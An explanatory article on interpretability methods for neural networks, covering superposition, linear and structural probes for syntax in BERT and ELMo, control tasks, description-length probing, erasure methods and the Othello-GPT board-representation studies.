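# Mapping what deep neural networks represent: probing, generation, automated description and their limits

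## What it means to say that a network represents something

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers write the procedure, but an automatic training process sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it. In between input and output, the network produces long lists of other numbers, and some of these plainly carry information, such as whether the photograph contains a dog or whether the subject of the sentence is plural. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the lists stand for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its present state. Researchers usually report a finding by saying that a network "represents" something, but they mean several different things by this, some much harder to establish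 than others.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A network does its arithmetic in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new one. To compute each new number, it multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer uses a different set of weights for each new number. The new list is the layer's activation for that input, and a single number in it is a unit, or neuron. The image network studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) has 12 layers, each of which produces 768 numbers for every patch of the picture. A network under study is called the target model.

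Training starts from more or less random weights. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Language models go through this process at least twice. In pre-training, they learn to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, they train further on a narrower task. For example, researchers can fine-tune BERT, an early language model from Google, to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones by attaching a small classifier to its last layer and training the two together. Neither pre-training nor fine-tuning assigns a meaning to any unit in the network.

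A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at a single position. Both parts add their result to the stream and leave the rest of it standing. Writing *h*ₗ for the vector after layer *l*, and leaving out a rescaling step:

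*h′*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁)

*h*ₗ = *h′*ₗ + MLPₗ(*h′*ₗ)

The vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Information that an early layer added can remain readable many layers later, whether or not any later step depends on it.

### More features than units

The obvious way to find out what a network represents is to record what each unit responds to. This works for some units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one particular angle, and gives seven separate arguments that curves are what activates them. But another unit in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images generated to excite this unit showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle quality that cats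 and cars share. Such units are called "polysemantic", and they make a computation hard to trace, because if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, there are 25 possible connections to untangle.

Language models are worse in this respect. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

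The leading explanation says that people have been looking at the wrong objects. A feature, meaning a property that an activation encodes, need not have a unit to itself. It can be a direction, a fixed vector *φ* in the space of possible activations. To find how strongly an activation *h* has the feature, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products (the dot product *φ*·*h*). On this view an activation is roughly a sum of features, each at its own strength:

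*h* ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + *α*₃*φ*₃ + …

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network also represents far more features than it has units. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere with one another, and a feature that is present makes others look slightly present too. This interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time.

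In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a small network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained it to encode five features of unequal importance in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, which can be drawn as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it represented all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero but leaves the 0.31 as noise.

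Single units in the residual stream are also hard to trust because nothing there favours one set of axes over another. If we rotated the whole space and undid the rotation in the weights that come next, the network would behave identically but have completely different units. So there is no reason to expect the stream's 412th number, taken alone, to mean anything.

All this is still a hypothesis for large models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over from their toy model. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic units can arise even when there are enough units for every feature, and that some features do not lie along any single direction. Describing features as directions seems best regarded as an approximation that works surprisingly often.

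### Decodable, used, faithful

Take an image network whose last activation has only three numbers. It answers "cat" when the score 2*h*₁ + 0*h*₂ − 1*h*₃ is above zero. Four photographs go through it:

| Photograph | Activation (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) | Outdoors? | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a lawn | (3, 1, 1) | yes | 5 | cat |
| Cat on a sofa | (3, 0, 2) | no | 4 | cat |
| Bicycle on a lawn | (0, 1, 2) | yes | −2 | no cat |
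| Lamp on a table | (0, 0, 1) | no | −1 | no cat |

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from activations. One trained to tell outdoor pictures from indoor ones can classify all four correctly using only the rule "*h*₂ is above 0.5", so the property is decodable. But the network does not use *h*₂, because the output weight on it is zero. Changing *h*₂ from 1 to 0, or to 1,000, in the first photograph leaves the score at 5.

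An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation, made to see how the output changes. Intervening on the first number gives a quite different result. Changing it from 3 to 0 in the photograph of the cat on the lawn lowers the score to −1, which flips the answer. Steering is an intervention that adds a direction *v* at some strength *α*, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*. With *v* = (1, 0, 0) and *α* = 3, the lamp's activation becomes (3, 0, 1), the score rises to 5, and the network answers "cat". Steering along (0, 1, 0) doesn't change the output at any strength.

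Suppose someone describes the first activation as "a cat outdoors, with the lawn counting as evidence for a cat". The first half is true of the activation, but the second half is plausible and false. A description is faithful if it is true of what the state encodes or does, not merely plausible. When a model trained to describe activations confidently makes an unfaithful statement, that statement is a confabulation. Someone has to check the weights or intervene on the network to tell which half of the description is true, because the photograph doesn't show this.

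Decodability is the easiest of the three claims to establish. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which no layer can add information about the input that the layer before it lacked. Any information a later layer has about an image is therefore already in the pixels, but the layers can make it easier to extract. In the image network ResNet-50, their simple probes for the content of a picture were wrong 99% of the time on the raw input and 31% of the time at the last block. A probe's score thus depends on how the information is encoded and how powerful the probe is.

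Trained networks also show a gap between the information a probe can decode and the information the network uses. Huang and Chang studied a network that counts the objects in an image, using activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run into another. In the last layers, probes could decode the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those patches' activations between runs did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes could barely decode the count, but copying one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. So a network may use a state even when probes score poorly on it.

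Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets in the right order, a task for which the required computation is known exactly. Probes recovered the depth of nesting moderately well (a correlation of about 0.67 in the harder versions of the task), but deleting the directions the probes had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking one attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, against 1.4 for a random link. Further interventions suggested that the attention step does use the deleted directions to select which position to attend to, so the deletion result shows only that the models can do the task without them. The models have two layers and one attention head each, and are far smaller than commercial systems.

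Interventions can also mislead in other ways. If every cat in the probe's training pictures sat on a lawn, the outdoor probe might rely on *h*₁, and changing *h*₁ would then seem to show that the network uses information about lawns. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that the features in a language model best aligned with a true/false probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behavior. A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a network may hold two copies of something, so that deleting one changes nothing.

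### What philosophers ask of a representation

Philosophers have long argued about what "representation" means. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses tree rings to show how little it takes to carry information, since the rings correlate with a tree's age whether or not any system uses that correlation. Information in this sense can never be wrong, but a representation can, according to *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), which compares a rock with a thermometer. Both convey the temperature, but it is natural to say that only the thermometer has the function of indicating it.

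Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns these intuitions into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Machine learning researchers often use "representation" more loosely, for any internal state, whether or not it meets these conditions.

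For the information condition, Harding requires a probe that succeeds on inputs outside its training set, because a small error guarantees that the activations *h* carry a good deal of information about a property *Z*. That information is *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*h*), the uncertainty about *Z* minus what remains after seeing *h*, and a probe's average error (its cross-entropy loss) can never be lower than what remains.

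The use condition requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe less certain about the property while barely changing the results of probes for other properties. The output must then get worse in an expected way. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might assign 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If the intervention removes information about whether the subject is singular or plural, these probabilities should move toward 50/50. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has damaged something else.

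Researchers can test for misrepresentation by reversing that test, correcting a suspected error in the activation and checking whether the output improves. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that BERT has encoded "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can push the activation toward "noun", leave the rest of it unchanged, and check whether BERT's output shifts toward "grammatical". In the toy network, a fox that produced (3, 1, 1) would be labelled "cat". Setting the first number to 0 would correct the label, so the first number misrepresented the fox. An error in the second number could not count as misrepresentation by this test, because correcting it would not improve the output.

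Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps versions of the first two conditions but drops the last, arguing that a representation can be accurate without leading to success, and vice versa. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right still works for a driver who stays on them, while a correct map reliably fails someone who holds it the wrong way round. This is a fair objection to making misrepresentation part of the definition, but errors are still useful for mapping a network. When BERT represents "waltzes" correctly, a description of its state matches a description of the sentence, so nobody can tell which of the two a method is producing. When BERT gets the word wrong, "the state encodes a verb" is true of the network but false of the sentence, so the two descriptions can be distinguished.

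### Ways of drawing the map

One approach is to choose a property, such as part of speech or truth, and train a probe to predict it from activations. This can find only properties that someone thought to look for. Without an intervention, it shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

Another method starts from a unit or direction and looks for the inputs that make it respond most strongly, either by searching a collection of examples or by generating an image from scratch. This gives evidence about what drives the unit, but doesn't show how the rest of the network uses its output. A person also still has to look at the images and say what they have in common.

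Researchers don't have time to label hundreds of thousands of units by hand, so they have a language model read the inputs that excite a unit and propose a short description. The same procedure works on the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in a polysemantic layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time.

The most recent approach trains an explainer, a model that takes in an activation and describes it, or answers questions about it, in ordinary language. Researchers don't have to choose a list of properties beforehand. But fluent text makes the faithfulness problem acute. An explainer can recover the original input from the activation and then infer a plausible answer from that input. Barez and colleagues describe this failure as severe and prevalent in existing systems.

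## Reading grammar out of BERT with trained probes

Probing is the simplest way to read a network's activations, and still one of the most common. Researchers who study language took it up early, because probes need labels and linguists had already labelled large collections of text by hand. They therefore used grammar to work out what a successful probe does and doesn't show.

### The recipe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT's seventh layer encodes parts of speech. She freezes the network, so that nothing she does later can alter its weights, and runs it on sentences in which people have already marked every word as a noun, a verb and so on. She saves the layer's activation for each word. On these saved lists she trains a small classifier, usually a linear one:

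*ŷ* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation, and training changes only *W* and *b*. These give each possible label a score, which softmax converts into a probability. She then tests the probe on sentences not used in training, and repeats the procedure at each of the other layers to find where the property is easiest to read.

Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes for image networks, kept them linear for two good reasons. The last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so a linear probe on an earlier layer measures how well the same kind of classifier can already do with that layer's activations. Training a linear probe is also a convex problem, so any local optimum is a global one, and a poor score can't be blamed on unlucky training.

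Alain and Bengio's probes improved at almost every step through ResNet-50, although the network was trained only to get its final output right. Probes could also expose faults. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately absurd network of 128 layers with a shortcut around the first half. It learned to classify handwritten digits, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half.

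They also found that in a small digit-reading network, random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2% before any training. A probe can therefore score well on a network that has learned nothing, so its score means little without something to compare it with.

### A parse tree as a set of distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, went beyond part-of-speech labels for single words and asked whether a language model's activations encode the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. In a dependency parse, every word except the root attaches to another word, as a subject does to its verb or an adjective to its noun. These links form a tree, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from Hewitt's essay *Finding Syntax with Structural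 Probes*, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it is right next to "was" in the sentence. The distances between all pairs of words are enough to rebuild the tree, because any two words at distance 1 are linked.

The structural probe is a single matrix *B*. To compare two words, the probe subtracts one activation from the other, multiplies the result by *B*, squares each number and adds up the squares:

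*d*_B(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)² = (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))ᵀ(*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))

Training adjusts *B* to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances *d*_T, over many sentences *s* that linguists have already parsed:

minimise over *B*:  Σ_s (1/|*s*|²) Σᵢⱼ | *d*_T(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) − *d*_B(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)² |

where |*s*| is the number of words in the sentence. The same *B* has to serve for every pair of words in every sentence.

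In "Cats on roofs sleep", "cats" attaches to "sleep", "on" to "cats", and "roofs" to "on". A hypothetical network with four-number activations might give "cats" (1, 0, 0, 3), "on" (1, 1, 0, 0), "roofs" (1, 1, 1, 3) and "sleep" (0, 0, 0, 2). The fourth number encodes something unrelated to grammar, and the trained *B* discards it.

| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance, raw | Squared distance after *B* |
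|---|---|---|---|
| cats – on | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| on – roofs | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| cats – sleep | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| cats – roofs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| on – sleep | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| roofs – sleep | 3 | 4 | 3 |

To draw a tree from such distances, one links the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. This gets one of the three links right (cats – sleep) on the raw activations, and all three after *B* is applied. Linking each word to the next one in the sentence would get two right, but would wrongly link "roofs" to "sleep".

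If every link in the tree has its own axis, at right angles to the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words is exactly the number of links between them. Unsquared distances can't all match the number of links once any word has three links. Hewitt and Manning also found that squared distances worked better in practice. They trained a second probe of the same kind to match the squared length of *Bh* to a word's depth in the tree, which shows which word in a link depends on the other. In the example, the squared lengths equal the words' depths: 0 for "sleep", 1 for "cats", 2 for "on" and 3 for "roofs".

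They tested the probes on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English. Besides two sizes of BERT, they probed ELMo, an older language model whose recurrent layers process a sentence one word at a time.

| What the probe reads | Correct links | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (link each word to the next) | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
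| The same vectors, averaged with their neighbours | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors, after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The most informative comparison is with the untrained layer, which mixes in context but has learned nothing from text. BERT-large beats it by almost 23 percentage points. The grammar also needs few dimensions, since *B* can reduce BERT-large's 1,024 numbers to 64 or 128 without losing accuracy.

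The trees are still worse than a good parser's. Hewitt points out that some of them attach "the" to a verb, which a parser would never do. He and Manning also concede that a deep neural probe would almost certainly recover more links. They gave up accuracy to test the narrow claim that one linear map turns the activations of any sentence into something close to its parse tree. The scores support that claim fairly well, given that BERT was never trained on parse trees.

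### Did the probe do the work?

A parser, like a syntactic probe, is a model trained to predict parse trees. According to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), the main difference between the two is what the researcher intends. This makes it hard to tell whether BERT encodes the grammar or the probe has learned to parse. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes a probing score as a function of the probing classifier, the network, the network's original data and the probe's own data. Any of these could contribute to a high score, and critics differ mainly in which of them they suspect.

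Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suspected the classifier. They gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, one of 45, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always be tag 17 and "ran" always tag 3. ELMo has no reason to encode such labels, so a probe should succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

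selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe does well on real grammar and badly on random labels. These are their results on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

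The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 points on the meaningless task. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer fixed this, but the most popular way to restrain a probe did not. That method was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training.

The nonlinear probe often mistook singular names ending in *s*, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper name separately, then combined them into a category that it had not found in ELMo.

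Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that a probe can identify the word itself more easily there.

Linear probes still may not suit every task. On the task of finding which word another word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe reached 92.3% accuracy and a bilinear one (the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words) reached 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe can't extract some of the information about syntax trees. But the nonlinear probe scored even higher, 93.0%, on random labels for the same task, so its extra accuracy is hard to interpret.

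Control tasks have also been criticised. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, asked why anyone should penalise memorisation, when memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that selectivity seems to mislead in one case. A probe that works by prompting the model learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a probe can't use anything in the activations to learn random labels.

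Random labels also test for only one kind of shortcut. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to predict a word's neighbours from that word's activation alone, choosing from 8,282 words. The probe predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time from BERT's third layer, compared with at most 12% before the first layer. A grammar probe might therefore recover a short stretch of the sentence and infer the grammar from that.

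An untrained network also mixes in context, but comparing against one may not control for this. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a trained network may simply store the neighbouring words in a form that is easier for a probe to use. Their objection is hard to dismiss for flexible probes. It seems weaker against the structural probe, which would have to parse with one fixed linear map, although nobody has proved that such a map can't do so.

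### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues took this reasoning to its extreme. They define the goal of probing as measuring the mutual information between a label *T* and an activation *R*, written *I*(*T*; *R*), which is the quantity in Harding's information condition.

By the data processing inequality, BERT can't add any information about grammar to what the sentence *S* already contains. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two sentences ever produce identical activations, which is almost certainly true. In that case one could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, so BERT hasn't lost any information either:

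*I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) = *I*(*T*; *S*)

BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and we know this without training a probe. The usual preference for simple probes also no longer applies. Any probe's error gives only a lower limit on the information present, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe finding the grammar in the activations and learning the task itself.

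They also measured how much BERT improves on fastText, a method that gives a word the same vector in every context. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It did better in all eleven on the grammatical relation between two linked words (subject, object and so on), with the largest gain in English. FastText reduced the uncertainty about the English relations from 4.48 bits to 1.00, and BERT reduced it to 0.45, a difference of about 12% of the initial uncertainty.

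In the other six languages, BERT did slightly worse than fastText on parts of speech. In theory this should be impossible, because BERT's activations also determine which word they belong to, and so contain at least as much information as fastText's word vectors. BERT did worse because real probes, trained on limited data, can't extract all of that information.

This points to the best reply to the theorem, which is that it matters how easily information can be extracted, not only whether it is present. An encrypted sentence also contains its whole parse tree, but nobody would say that the encrypted text represents grammar. Alain and Bengio had made the same point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a page of raw computer code. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would help someone escape the lion in time. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that a network can make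 grammar easier to extract, and called on others to define "ease of extraction" properly.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a way to measure it. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With 45 possible tags and no probe, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of 95%, a label takes only −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. But getting the probe to Bob also takes bits.

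In one version of the scheme, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at full price. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and carry on:

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(next block of labels | its activations)

Here *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ the probability that the probe trained after block *i* gives to the correct labels in the next block. If the activations make the property easy to read, the probe becomes accurate early and the total stays small. In the other version, Alice sends the probe itself, and more precise weights take more bits to send. The two versions gave similar results.

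Description length distinguished real tags from random ones more reliably than accuracy did. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, Voita and Titov's probe was *more* accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the description length was still shorter for the real tags (163 thousand bits against 267 thousand). At the first contextual layer, the gap grew to 85 thousand bits against 470 thousand. They repeated the test on the word vectors with ten different probe settings. Accuracy was misleading in eight of them, and description length in none.

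The random tags required a larger probe than the real ones. When training could remove unneeded units, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random tags.

Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones, though less sharply. For grammatical relations, it was 80 thousand bits with ELMo's first layer and 103 thousand with a randomly initialised version. Of all these measures, description length best fits what people usually mean when they say that a network has made grammar explicit. But it still measures what an outside reader can do with the activations, not whether BERT's later layers use the grammar.

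### Erasing the property

Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), proposed removing the property from the activations and checking whether BERT gets worse at its own task of filling in missing words. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property supplies a direction *w*, and one subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it:

*h̃* = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

In the toy network that recognises cats, erasing the outdoor probe's direction sets *h*₂ to zero, but *h*₂ never affects the answer. In a real network, other directions often carry the same information as the erased one. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes its direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats.

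*LEACE* (2023), which introduced an exact formula for linear erasure, repeated the experiment on BERT one layer at a time. Erasing part of speech made little difference to BERT's predictions until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. But probes read part of speech best from earlier layers, so probe scores across layers are a poor guide to where a network depends on a property. Erasure in the early layers may also have made little difference because later layers could work out the part of speech again from the information that remained.

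Erasure can also remove more than the intended property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE, and gave each method a control that removes random directions. In one test on BERT, the word-prediction score started at 56.98. It fell to 16.96 when INLP removed the property, but fell further, to 9.24, with INLP's random control, so this result provides no evidence about grammar. With LEACE, removing the property lowered the score to 48.20, while the random control left it at 56.54, so that drop does seem to come from the property itself. Mean projection gave similar results.

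### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now also train probes for things other than grammar, such as the positions of pieces on a game board and the truth of a statement, but work on grammar continues. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the structural probe and a successor, the Polar Probe, to newer models. The Polar Probe also predicts the direction and type of each link. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses Hewitt and Liang's random tags as a baseline for its part-of-speech scores.

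Control tasks are now also used for questions that aren't about words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from the step-by-step reasoning of the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether patching a given activation into another run will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the model was. The study therefore trains control probes on the real labels, shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This control is better here than giving each word a random label, because it measures how well a probe can score from position alone, which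 was a likely shortcut.

Barez and colleagues recommend that every probing study report a control task, use the least powerful probe that will do, and give results for all layers and several random seeds instead of a single best score. They also recommend testing with an intervention, such as erasure or activation patching, before saying that a model uses what the probe found. They regard a probe mainly as a quick way to find hypotheses worth testing by other means. They make an exception for probes that only have to warn when a model is about to misbehave. Such a probe has to be reliable, but it doesn't matter whether the model itself uses the signal.

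## Reading a board position out of Othello-GPT

The rules of a board game determine which facts matter, whereas nobody knows exactly which facts about grammar BERT needs to fill in a missing word. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves, then looked for the board position in its activations.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current board.

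### A network that has seen only moves

Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each activation is a vector of 512 numbers. Each training game is a sequence of up to 60 tokens, and each token, such as "E3" or "D6", names the square where a player put a disc. Nothing in the data indicates that the squares form a grid or that the discs have colours. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on a much smaller set of championship games.

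The synthetic-game network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. Li and colleagues also trained a version on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain its performance.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the error rates at each probe's best layer:

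| Probe | Untrained network | Championship network | Synthetic-game network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes did far better, but they raise the familiar concern, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises, that the probe computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Comparison with the untrained network only partly addresses this concern, because Kunz and Kuhlmann's objection that training may just make the moves easier for a probe to use applies here too.

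### Editing a square

Li and colleagues got a better answer by intervening on the network's activations. They gave the network a partial game and picked one square to change, say from white to black. They then adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the new colour. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore information about the original board.

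If the network uses the board that the probe reads, its predictions should now be the legal moves on the edited board. Li and colleagues took the network's top *N* predictions, where *N* is the number of legal moves on that board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Across 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The result on impossible boards is more impressive because the network can't have seen any game that leads to them.

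### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this conclusion resulted from how the discs were labelled. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, the accuracy of linear probes rose from at most 75% to 99.6%.

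The labels matter a great deal. Suppose, for example, that one number in an activation is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

| About to move | Disc | Activation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | (1, 1) | black |
| Black | yours | (−1, 1) | white |
| White | mine | (1, −1) | white |
| White | yours | (−1, −1) | black |

A linear probe for "black" computes a score *a*·*h*₁ + *b*·*h*₂ + *c*. For any *a* and *b*, the scores of the two black discs add up to 2*c*, and so do those of the two white discs, so no linear probe can score both black discs above both white ones. A nonlinear probe can multiply *h*₁ by *h*₂, which gives 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe for "mine" needs only *h*₁.

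The new probes also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, with no gradient descent, and got an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction gave an average of 0.02. They also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changes. This is further evidence that the network's computation is organised around whose turn it is.

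The earlier linear probes may not have been reading the board at all. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested a classifier that did not use Othello-GPT. It was given which player had placed each disc and when, but did not work out any flips. On the black/white labels, it got 80% of squares right, while a linear probe on Othello-GPT got only 74%. On the mine/yours labels, the classifier got 81% and the linear probe got 99%, so the probe closed 92% of the gap between the classifier and a perfect score.

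So a failed probe may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong categories. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". People watching a game see black and white discs, but the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". This is obvious in hindsight, but there is no general method for finding such categories in advance. Nanda and colleagues imagine a physics model with a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly, and the second description may be more natural if the model computes gravity.

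Even the successful probes may miss some structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that these probes learn "C4 is mine" and "D4 is mine" as separate directions, although squares and colours are distinct concepts.

### One board or many small rules

The edits show that the network uses an internal representation of the board, but not how it computes one. The obvious method is to replay the game one move at a time, but that can take 60 sequential steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers.

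*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin et al., 2024) found that Othello-GPT seems to rely on many local rules. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". The rule is sometimes wrong, for example when B4 is really "mine", and later layers then have to correct the mistake. Some neurons detect particular lines of discs that make a move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns in Othello, and single neurons in three of the layers could identify about 75% of them almost perfectly. Lin and colleagues thought the network probably has only a collection of independent rules, but they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm as well.

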